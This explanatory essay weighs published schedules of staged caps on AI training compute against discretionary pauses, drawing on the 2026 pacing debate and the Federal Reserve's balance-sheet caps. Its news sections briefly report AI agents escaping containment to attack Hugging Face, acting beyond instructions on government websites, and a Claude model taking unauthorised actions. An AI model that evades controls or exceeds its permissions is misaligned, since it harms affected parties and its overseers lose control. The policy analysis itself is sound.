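# Pre-committed schedules for staged caps on AI training compute or deployment scale

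## What a staged cap is, and where the idea stands at the end of 2026

A staged cap on artificial intelligence (AI) limits either the computing power a developer may use to train a model or the scale at which the developer may run one, and the limit changes in steps. A pre-committed schedule is a list or formula, published before the steps take effect, that sets the size and timing of each step. Both belong to a wider debate about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of the most advanced ("frontier") AI capability without stopping it. In 2026, employees and chief executives of AI companies, state legislators and the White House took part in that debate, and most of them argued over whether to slow down and who should decide. A pre-committed schedule raises the narrower question of whether people find a limit more credible when its later steps are made public long before they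 take effect.

### Compute, caps and schedules

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, some 53,000 of these chips would need a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten times as many would need a week to reach 10^26. Real runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that training compute had grown roughly fourfold a year since 2010.

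Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model after training, whether for customers or inside the company. A single answer uses far less compute than a training run, but over the life of a widely used system, the total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A limit on training compute does not restrict deployment scale, which is how widely a company runs the finished model. Deployment scale can be measured by inference compute, users or the number of copies running at once.

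A schedule can cap either training compute or deployment scale. Suppose a regulator published the table below in December 2026. The numbers are illustrative, and the right-hand column shows what training compute would be if it kept growing fourfold a year from the same starting point.

| From | Largest training run allowed | Fourfold growth, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
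| 1 January 2028 | 1 × 10^27 FLOP | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 1 January 2029 | 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 8 × 10^27 FLOP |

Developers could still double their largest run every year, but by the third step they would have a quarter of the compute the old trend would have given them. All three are calendar steps, which take effect on their dates regardless of events. If the last line instead read "from 1 January 2029, provided that outside auditors have approved the developer's security", it would be a conditional step. The regulator might also add an escape clause, a provision setting out in advance when and how the regulator may suspend the table.

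Under this table, a limit of 10^27 FLOP takes effect on 1 January 2028 without anyone making a decision that day. If there were no table and the regulator announced the same limit that morning, it would have the same legal force, but it would be a discretionary decision, and people would ask why the regulator chose that day and that level.

### Existing thresholds cap nothing

Laws already use compute thresholds, measured in FLOP, to impose duties on AI developers, but these thresholds don't cap training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order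 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26. Companies above it had to tell the government about their training plans, report how they protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and share the results of tests in which people try to make it misbehave. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

These are reporting thresholds. A company that crosses one takes on duties, but if it meets them, it may train with ten or a hundred times as much compute. Heim and Koessler, who defend such thresholds, recommend using training compute as an "initial filter" to identify which models regulators should examine, because it can be measured before training starts and is hard to fake. They also call it a crude proxy for risk, since some large models are harmless and some small ones may be harmful, and they argue that compute alone should generally not determine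 which safeguards a developer must adopt. They would allow precautionary measures based on compute, as long as regulators can lift them later.

That reservation matters more for a cap than for a threshold. A company can deal with a badly placed threshold by doing some paperwork and testing, but a badly placed cap blocks a harmless model or lets through one that does a lot of harm. Anyone who proposes a cap in FLOP is using the measure for a purpose that its main academic advocates thought it too rough for.

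American controls on chip exports come closer to a cap. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, buyers that had not passed a security review in a large middle group of countries could import up to 50,000 advanced chips per country, or 100,000 if their government reached an agreement with Washington, as Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* recounts. These were numerical ceilings, but they limited hardware purchases abroad rather than the size of training runs, and they never came into operation. In its rule of 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and says that it "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The new rule requires a licence before a data centre may give companies based in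 China and certain other countries access to the computing power of more than roughly 750 top-end chips. Officials judge each application above that threshold, so the outcome is again discretionary.

### The pacing debate of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company gave few specifics but loosely modelled the idea on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The US government was moving cautiously at the time. President Trump had cancelled a May signing event for an order on reviewing frontier models because he did not want to endanger the American lead in AI. He later signed the order without ceremony. Fortune (2026) described the arrangement as a voluntary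 collaboration with the companies.

The debate took its vocabulary from the July letter, in which employees of AI companies asked for government support for an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). They did not ask for a slowdown of a particular size. AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean moderating the time at which developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said they were not certain that the benefits of pacing outweighed the downsides, though they thought preparation worthwhile.

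On 3 September, the legislators behind frontier-safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on AI companies to set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). They expected the technology to advance faster than government could act.

Nine days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had become convinced that developers must slow down because AI systems were speeding up the building of their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress,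 and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting". Anthropic committed on its own only to admitting the evaluators, and Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that every measure that would slow the company depended on others.

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support, while Trump refused. Trump and six technology companies nonetheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is a voluntary document on company oversight that covers internal controls, an external auditor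 and a board committee. Nobody has reported that it limits compute.

In November Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and the industry then made a series of proposals. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models better. On 30 November Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and repeated that he thought a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Within hours OpenAI answered with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed people in intelligence.

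### No published schedule found

A news search on 4 December 2026 found no government or company that had published a schedule of caps on training compute or deployment scale. This is weak evidence, because a single search may have missed one. The proposals that attracted the most attention that autumn all lack at least one necessary part of such a schedule.

OpenAI's proposal is the closest in spirit to a staged cap, a limit that rises in stages. Altman wrote that the limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety grows, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki named neither an initial level nor a starting date. The company's statement eight days later also gave neither. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto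 puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the limit. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), no other developer had signed up.

Amodei's principles include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successor. This limits the speed of development but not the size of training runs. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, with no stages. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the revision of a frontier-AI bill about incident reports, disclosure and audits.

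### Four audiences

Every limit on frontier AI announced or proposed so far was, or would be, set by someone's judgement at the time. People who weren't involved in the decision then have to guess at the reasons, and their fears depend on what they stand to lose.

If one company says it has capped its training runs, its competitors can see the announcement but little of what happens in its data centres. They fear a bluff, because a competitor that slows down in response to an empty promise falls behind for nothing. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards, and says that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

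Investors are more likely to suspect an undisclosed accident. Amodei presumably expected this suspicion when Anthropic postponed a training run in November, eleven days after its shares began trading. He wrote that the delay "was not caused by any safety incidents", as quoted in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Courts and the firms under a cap worry about favouritism. An official who sets a limit on the day it takes effect usually knows which company is about to train which model. If only one firm's next run exceeds the new limit, that firm will say the official targeted it, and a judge may find the charge hard to dismiss. Limits that companies agree among themselves risk an antitrust case, because competitors would be jointly restricting their output. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.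 By early November lawyers were already advising on the matter, as in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Fist and Khan's group wants any intervention to avoid penalising the more cautious laboratories or concentrating power in a few companies. China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies".

The public has seen enough commitments reversed to suspect that new ones are only for show. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar replied to Amodei's November essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the promise to admit outside evaluators but judged that the laboratories had not granted the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Governments have done no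 better. One president's executive order lasted only until the next president took office, and the ceilings on chip exports ended without ever being enforced.

The evidence for these four readings is mostly indirect. It consists of a company's complaint, an executive's denial, some legal advice and a congressman's post. No one has yet surveyed how any of these groups interprets a limit on AI. But the suspicions are reasonable, and they all arise because someone chose the limit when they had private reasons to choose it. A schedule moves that choice to an earlier date. Can that change how people interpret a cap? And what would make them believe that someone will honour its later steps when the time comes?

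## What observers infer from a limit, and what a schedule changes

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining (the initial stage of training) of its next model until January at the earliest. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. When Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, he denied that there had been an incident or "a credible concern" that one had occurred, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

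Amodei listed things that had not caused the decision, which companies don't usually do. He had good reason to, because people who see an unannounced limit ask what the person who set it knows. Over the preceding weekend, insiders had passed around rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company had not confirmed the rumours and some experts thought them overblown. Earlier that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, a finding that might justify a delay even without an accident.

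The length of the delay also raised questions. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The more ground a company would lose by pausing, the less likely it seems that it would pause without a pressing reason. Anthropic had also paused in response to incidents before. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in the summer the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5. During that episode it moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Someone who remembered the summer could reasonably suspect a third incident in November.

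Investors did not behave as if they had learned of one. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day to close at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise doesn't show that investors believed Amodei, though. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated market report, lists the company's addition to a major share index and a high revenue estimate as reasons to buy, and the delay as bad news. An investor who believed the encryption rumour instead of Amodei might also have bought the shares, because such a breakthrough could be worth a lot of money.

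Observers had less to guess about OpenAI's pauses in August and September, because the public already knew of incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the July attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI's models evaded the controls that kept them off the internet during security tests. On 18 August the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives as reasons the July attack and early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level on OpenAI's scale of cybersecurity risk.

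In September OpenAI halted training again, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several cases in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Observers already knew about the incidents, but they could still infer from the halt how seriously the company took them. The response looked large compared with the known harm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), one of the agencies concerned, said the agents had accessed no non-public information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

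Competitors also draw conclusions from a limit. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. In effect, Anthropic treated OpenAI's caution as evidence of weaker safeguards. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own summer pause.

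### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The inputs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Imagine 1,000 occasions on which a developer might be hiding a serious incident, and suppose that it really is hiding one on 100 of them. Before seeing anything else, an observer should put the chance of a hidden incident at 10%. Now suppose that a developer with no published schedule pauses 80% of the time after an incident and 10% of the time otherwise. That makes 80 pauses with an incident behind them and 90 without. An observer who sees a pause should therefore put the chance of an incident at 80 in 170, or 47%:

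(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47

Suppose instead that the developer had announced a year earlier that it would pause this month. It pauses on all 1,000 occasions, and an incident has occurred on 100 of them, so the chance of an incident stays at 10%. Observers learn nothing from the pause because it would have happened either way.

The developer might also stop at a time that is not on the schedule. Suppose the chance of such an extra stop is 60% after an incident and 2% otherwise. Both figures are lower than for a developer without a schedule. After an incident, a developer with a schedule can sometimes wait for the next planned pause, and if there has been no incident, it has little reason to add another pause. Of the extra stops, 60 would follow an incident and 18 would not, so observers who saw an extra stop would put the chance of an incident at 77%.

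| What observers see | Probability after an incident | Probability with no incident | Resulting chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No schedule, and a pause | 0.80 | 0.10 | 47% |
| No schedule, and no pause | 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.4% |
| A scheduled pause | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| A schedule, and an extra stop | 0.60 | 0.02 | 77% |
| A schedule, and no extra stop | 0.40 | 0.98 | 4.3% |

When limits follow a published schedule, observers can learn more from a departure from the schedule than from a step that happens as planned. Suppose a regulator announces in December 2026 that a cap of 10^27 FLOP will take effect in January 2028. If the cap takes effect as planned, nobody can infer from it what officials discovered the month before. If officials suddenly cut the cap to half that level, observers would have good reason to ask what they had discovered.

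A schedule mainly benefits a careful developer with nothing to hide. On the 900 occasions without an incident, a developer with no schedule pauses 90 times and comes under suspicion each time. With a schedule, it makes a suspicious stop only 18 times. Suspicion can also reinforce itself, because developers who expect people to misread a precautionary pause will make fewer of them, and each remaining pause will look worse. If the rate of precautionary pauses falls from 10% to 5%, the chance that there is an incident behind any given pause rises from 47% to 64%.

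A schedule can hide accidents from the public. On these figures, a developer without a schedule pauses after 80 of its 100 incidents, while a developer with one makes an unscheduled pause after only 60 and can deal with some of the others quietly during a planned pause. Anyone who relies on pauses as a warning is better off without the schedule, unless developers must report incidents separately, as Amodei's proposed legislation would require.

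A denial can also reduce suspicion. Suppose every developer with no incident denies having had one, and half of those with an incident lie. The 170 unscheduled pauses would then produce 40 false denials and 90 true ones, so a developer that denied an incident would have a 31% chance of having had one. If only one in ten of those with an incident lied, the chance would fall to 8%, which is below the starting point. A publicly traded company risks lawsuits if it deceives investors about something important, so Amodei's denial may be more credible than the same words from a private company. But a developer has to issue a new denial for each pause, and a denial covers only the explanation that the speaker thinks to rule out. Amodei's statement about incidents did not address the encryption rumour.

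### What a schedule still reveals

Observers can ask why someone decided to adopt a schedule. More than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories signed the July letter on pacing, and critics quickly called it regulatory capture and virtue signalling, according to The AI Daily Brief. A company that adopted an actual cap could expect closer scrutiny of its motives.

American securities law offers a comparison. Executives often know things about their company that investors do not, so any sale of their own shares looks suspicious. Rule 10b5-1 gives them a defence against a charge of insider trading if they commit in advance to selling specified amounts. Such a plan does not always end suspicion. Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, sold about 60% of his shares on 9 November 2020, the day the company announced that its coronavirus vaccine worked. Pfizer said the sale followed a preset plan,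 but CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) recounts that word of the sale dampened the good news.

*SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* associates a substantial share of executives' newly started trading plans with bad news that the company had yet to disclose. Executives also tended to end plans early when performance was about to improve, which saved them from selling at a low price. Starting a plan and ending it early had therefore become the informative acts, as the arithmetic above would suggest. Later research disagrees about how common such behaviour is. *Cancellable Insider Trading Plans* (Lenkey, 2019) uses a theoretical model of the rule and finds that planning ahead generally benefits both executives and outsiders when the gap in their knowledge is large enough. In that model, the executive's best plan balances diversifying investments against exploiting the right to cancel trades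 selectively.

A developer could use a cap in a similar way. It might publish one shortly before an accident becomes known, so that the pause looks planned, or drop one when it finds a method worth scaling up. The comparison is imperfect because an executive profits from a well-timed sale, while a cap that really restricts a developer puts it at a disadvantage. That should make faking caution less attractive. A long gap between publication and the first step would also help, because a developer with a secret problem in December 2026 gains little from a limit that begins in January 2028.

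Some caps, however, require no sacrifice. Suppose nobody intends to use more than 8 × 10^26 FLOP for a single run in 2028. A developer could then accept a limit of 10^27 whether or not it cared about safety, and observers would learn nothing from its acceptance. Outsiders rarely know a developer's plans, so they may mistake such a limit for a sacrifice. The first step in the illustrative table at the start has this weakness because it allows exactly what the old trend would have reached. A developer that signed up to the whole table would show little restraint until the second step.

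A developer that has fallen behind can even gain from a cap. If the leader plans a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 2028 and its rival plans one of 9 × 10^26, a limit of 10^27 halves the leader's run and leaves the rival's unchanged. The leader's run would then be about a tenth larger than the rival's, instead of more than twice as large. People will therefore ask whether the developer proposing a cap is ahead or behind. Trump applied the same reasoning to countries in September when he told reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot."

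Anthropic has faced this suspicion too. A week after Amodei's September essay, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was thinking of launching a model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra. This could mean that Anthropic asked everyone to slow down because it was under pressure, but it is equally consistent with Amodei wanting a common slowdown and being unwilling to slow down alone in the meantime. The November delay is somewhat better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic put itself at a disadvantage while its competitors were free to continue.

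### Announcements that forecast and announcements that bind

The 10% result depends on observers believing that the pause would happen either way. If they think the developer might not keep to the published date, the pause becomes informative again. Suppose a developer keeps to its date 95% of the time when it has an incident, but only 60% of the time when it does not. A pause on the announced date then raises observers' estimate of the chance of an incident from 10% to 15%, which is still much less than 47%.

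Economists have terms for this difference. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) divides forward guidance, the statements central banks publish about their future interest rates, into two kinds. A Delphic statement, named after the Greek oracle, forecasts what the speaker expects to happen and will probably do about it. An Odyssean statement publicly commits the speaker to an action, as Odysseus committed himself by having his crew tie him to the mast.

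The wording of a statement may not show whether it is a promise or a forecast. In January 2012 the Federal Reserve said that it expected to keep interest rates exceptionally low until "late 2014". This could have been a promise to hold them down even if the economy recovered sooner, or merely a forecast that the economy would stay weak until then. *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012, conference draft) calls guidance Odyssean if it commits the speaker to depart from its normal behaviour, which means the speaker will be tempted to break its word. It calls all other guidance Delphic.

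Their data also contain some of the best available evidence that people read hidden information into surprise decisions. Between February 1994 and June 2007, the Federal Reserve's statements sometimes led markets to expect higher interest rates than before. Forecasters then lowered their unemployment forecasts for the next three quarters and raised their inflation forecasts, although higher rates normally slow an economy, raising unemployment and lowering inflation. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the forecasters thought the central bank was responding to non-public information about the economy's strength. That information may have been the bank staff's better analysis of public figures rather than secret data. An AI company could likewise pause because it takes a published test result more seriously than others do.

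The evidence that people can distinguish a commitment from a forecast is weaker. A later study, *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), attributes the forecasters' odd reactions entirely to Delphic guidance (forecasts). It leaves much of the movement in interest-rate futures on announcement days unexplained, so successful Odyssean guidance (commitments) could account for some of it. The study also estimates that from late 2011, after the Federal Reserve began attaching dates to its guidance, the Fed's Odyssean statements increased economic activity and brought inflation closer to target. That is encouraging for a published schedule, but investors had studied the Fed's statements for decades, whereas AI companies have announced only a handful of pauses.

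Nearly everything AI companies said in 2026 about slowing down was Delphic, meaning that it forecast what they might do without committing them to it. In July Altman told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's statement in September that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed and other issues emerged was also a forecast. Such a warning makes the next pause less surprising, but observers will still take that pause as a sign that an issue has emerged. OpenAI also said that it would resume training "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards. This sounds more like a commitment, but OpenAI decides when it is confident, so the statement never obliges it to act against its own judgement.

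Amodei makes a similar statement in his November essay. He believes that people can build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A company that had reached that conclusion would presumably want to stop anyway, so he is describing its preferences. His plan to extend the delay if safety progress in January disappoints him also describes a preference. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he presents the company's voluntary measures, including a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve its successors, as experiments rather than permanent commitments. His principles for legislation would bind developers if Congress enacted them.

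One earlier promise did pass the Odyssean test. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, which could have meant stopping while competitors continued. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026 when it revised its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic had written the policy and could change it without anyone else's consent.

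## A tested case: the Federal Reserve's published caps on shrinking its bond holdings

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has twice limited itself with a staged cap published in advance. After the 2008 financial crisis, it bought trillions of dollars of bonds to support the economy. When it later wanted to own fewer, it set monthly limits on how fast its holdings could shrink, and it announced the steps beforehand so that investors would not take each one as news about interest rates. The first programme ran from 2017 to 2019 and the second from 2022 to 2025.

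### The turmoil of 2013

When the Fed buys bonds, their prices rise and their yields (the annual return to a buyer) fall, which makes borrowing cheaper throughout the economy. The Fed's balance sheet grew from about $800 billion in 2007 to about $4.5 trillion in 2015, according to a statement at a U.S. Senate hearing. The Fed was still buying bonds on 22 May 2013, when its chairman, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that it could slow its purchases "in the next few meetings" if the labour market kept improving. On 19 June he gave a rough timetable, in which purchases would slow later that year and end by the middle of 2014 if the economy developed as expected.

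The yield on 10-year government bonds rose from 1.94% the day before his first remark to 2.60% on 25 June, according to Federal Reserve data. The Fed had not yet reduced its purchases or changed its interest rate, but investors began to expect higher interest rates as well. Fischer (2017), in *Monetary Policy Expectations and Surprises*, a speech he gave as the Fed's vice chairman, suggests that some of the investors who misjudged the bond purchases also revised their interest rate forecasts because they took the decision about bonds as evidence of what the Fed would do next with rates.

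Bernanke's timetable was surprisingly close to what the Fed thought investors already expected. Shortly before the June meeting, the New York Fed surveyed the firms that trade with it directly, and the median firm expected purchases to slow from December and end the following June. One possible explanation is that these firms follow the Fed more closely than other people do. Only 19% of them expected the slowdown to start in 2014 or later, compared with 36% in a wider survey of forecasters. Jeremy Stein, a former Fed governor whom Fischer cites, offered another explanation. He thought some investors had borrowed heavily to bet that the purchases would last much longer, and had to sell quickly when Bernanke confirmed the majority view. Stein doubted that even very careful communication could have prevented this.

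### How the caps worked

When a bond matures, the borrower repays the principal. The Fed had been spending these repayments on new bonds, which kept its holdings steady. Under the new plan, it would reinvest only the part of each month's repayments that exceeded a cap. If $20 billion of government bonds matured in a month with a $6 billion cap, the Fed would buy $14 billion of new ones and its holdings would fall by $6 billion. If only $4 billion matured, it would buy none and its holdings would fall by $4 billion. The cap limited how fast the holdings shrank and never required the Fed to sell bonds.

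The Federal Reserve's *FOMC issues addendum to the Policy Normalization Principles and Plans* (2017), published in June, set out the steps without a starting date. The Fed's policy committee said it "anticipates" the caps, which is the wording of a forecast (a Delphic statement). In September the committee ordered the reduction to begin, and the New York Fed's *Statement Regarding Reinvestment in Treasury Securities and Agency Mortgage-Backed Securities* (2017) gave dates for each step. The table also includes the second programme's schedule, from a New York Fed notice (2022).

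| Period | Monthly cap, government bonds | Monthly cap, mortgage and housing-agency bonds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2017 | $6 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| January–March 2018 | $12 billion | $8 billion | $20 billion |
| April–June 2018 | $18 billion | $12 billion | $30 billion |
| July–September 2018 | $24 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion |
| From October 2018 | $30 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion |
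| June–August 2022 | $30 billion | $17.5 billion | $47.5 billion |
| From September 2022 | $60 billion | $35 billion | $95 billion |

The first programme started slowly, with caps that allowed a reduction of at most $300 billion, or about 7% of the balance sheet, over its first twelve months.

These steps followed a calendar that investors could look up, but the end of the programme depended on the committee's judgement. The top caps would stay in place until the committee judged that the Fed held no more securities than it needed to run monetary policy efficiently. The 2017 plan gave no figure for that level, which the Fed expected to learn more about along the way. The plan also had an escape clause, under which the committee would be prepared to resume reinvesting if the economic outlook worsened enough to justify a sizeable cut in interest rates.

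### The quiet start and the "automatic pilot"

Investors reacted calmly to the first reduction, though the schedule may not be the only reason. In April 2017, two months before the Fed published any caps, the minutes of its March meeting showed that most members expected to change the reinvestment policy later that year. The firms in the New York Fed's survey had, on average, put a 71% chance on no such announcement before 2018. Yet yields ended the afternoon 0.03 to 0.04 percentage points lower. Fischer suspected that investors stayed calm because few of them held a firm view about the date, unlike in 2013. The Fed had also begun surveying a wider range of investors and asking how certain they were, so it had a better idea of what would surprise them.

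The last scheduled increase in the caps took effect in October 2018. By 19 December, financial conditions had tightened and growth abroad had slowed. The Fed raised its interest rate that day for the fourth time that year, and a reporter asked its chairman, Jerome Powell, what might make it change the bond reduction. Powell said that people who worked at the Fed in 2013 and 2014 had learned how sensitive markets were to news about its bond holdings. They had therefore decided to put the reduction on "automatic pilot" and respond to events with interest rates alone. "I don't see us changing that," he said, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Powell's Press Conference* (2018).

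The S&P 500 index fell 1.5% by the close. BloombergQuint's *Markets Signal 2019 Focus Will Be Fed's Balance-Sheet Unwind* linked the fall to this remark and quoted a fund manager who complained that the Fed had not discussed slowing the reduction. The Fed also raised interest rates that day, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall the remark caused. But investors had reason to dislike the remark. The cap did not change that day, but they learned that Powell did not intend to change it even though conditions had worsened. He had told the same audience that interest-rate decisions were "not on a preset course", which made the fixed cap more noticeable.

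Twenty months earlier, Fischer already thought that a central bank could be too predictable if its policy followed a path regardless of economic data, though it could hardly be too predictable in how it responded to the data.

The Fed kept the reduction on automatic pilot only briefly. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Powell's Press Conference* (2019) records that six weeks later, on 30 January 2019, Powell opened his next press conference by promising to cover the committee's decisions on interest rates and the balance sheet. On 20 March the Fed released revised plans and said that it would wind down the reduction earlier than expected. In the Federal Reserve's *Chair Powell's Press Conference* (2019), Powell recalled that the Fed had long intended to stop at the smallest balance sheet with which it could conduct policy efficiently, and he did not describe the change as a break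 with the schedule. Because the committee had never specified that size, it could stop early without contradicting the published plan.

The Fed still misjudged how far it could shrink its holdings. In September 2019, strains in the market for overnight loans between financial institutions surprised policymakers, and the Fed had to inject money. According to Econoday's *Recap of FOMC plans to reduce the size of reserve holdings*, the Fed's holdings had fallen by about $665 billion, to around $3.6 trillion, by October.

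### The second programme

During the pandemic the Fed bought bonds again, on a larger scale. In 2022 it prepared investors in stages for the reduction of its holdings, with general principles in January, more detail in the minutes of its March meeting and a full plan in May, according to the Cleveland Fed's *The FOMC's Plan for Significantly Reducing the Federal Reserve's Securities Holdings* (2022). The caps reached their maximum after three months, compared with a year in the previous round, and the maximum was nearly twice as high.

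A banking crisis seriously tested this schedule in March 2023. *Back to Normal* (Casalena, 2026) recounts how the Fed left the caps unchanged and lent to banks through a separate emergency programme. The Fed could keep to the schedule because it had another way to deal with the emergency.

The committee made the later changes at its discretion. In May 2024 it decided to lower the cap on government bonds from $60 billion a month to $25 billion, and in April 2025 the cap fell to $5 billion. Lorie Logan, president of the Dallas Fed, had argued in January 2024 that a slower pace would make the Fed less likely to have to stop prematurely. On 29 October 2025 the committee announced that the reduction would end on 1 December, two weeks after Powell had hinted at it, according to Continuum Economics' *FOMC eases by 25bps, to conclude quantitative tightening on December 1* (2025). Money was becoming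 scarcer in short-term lending markets, as it had in 2019, but this time the Fed had slowed the reduction well before ending it.

The Fed's bond holdings also shrank by less than the headline figure of $95 billion a month. Because repayments on mortgage bonds never reached their $35 billion cap in more than three years, as Investing.com's *Fed to ends balance sheet reductions on December 1st* (2025) points out, the cap made no difference to that part of the portfolio.

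### What the event studies found

Economists call this kind of reduction quantitative tightening. *Quantitative Tightening Around the Globe* (Du, Forbes and Luzzetti, 2024) examines how markets responded to it in seven advanced economies, including the United States. The paper identifies 48 occasions when a central bank released news about shrinking its holdings, and measures how yields and other prices moved around those dates, allowing for other economic news and for surprises in interest-rate decisions. Of these, 15 were general discussions, 28 were concrete plans, and 5 concerned slowing or stopping the reduction.

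Announcements were associated with an average rise of 4 to 8 basis points in the yields of government bonds with a year or more to run. Concrete plans had a larger effect, while general discussions had no significant effect. Yields did not move significantly differently on days when central banks actually reduced their holdings than on other days.

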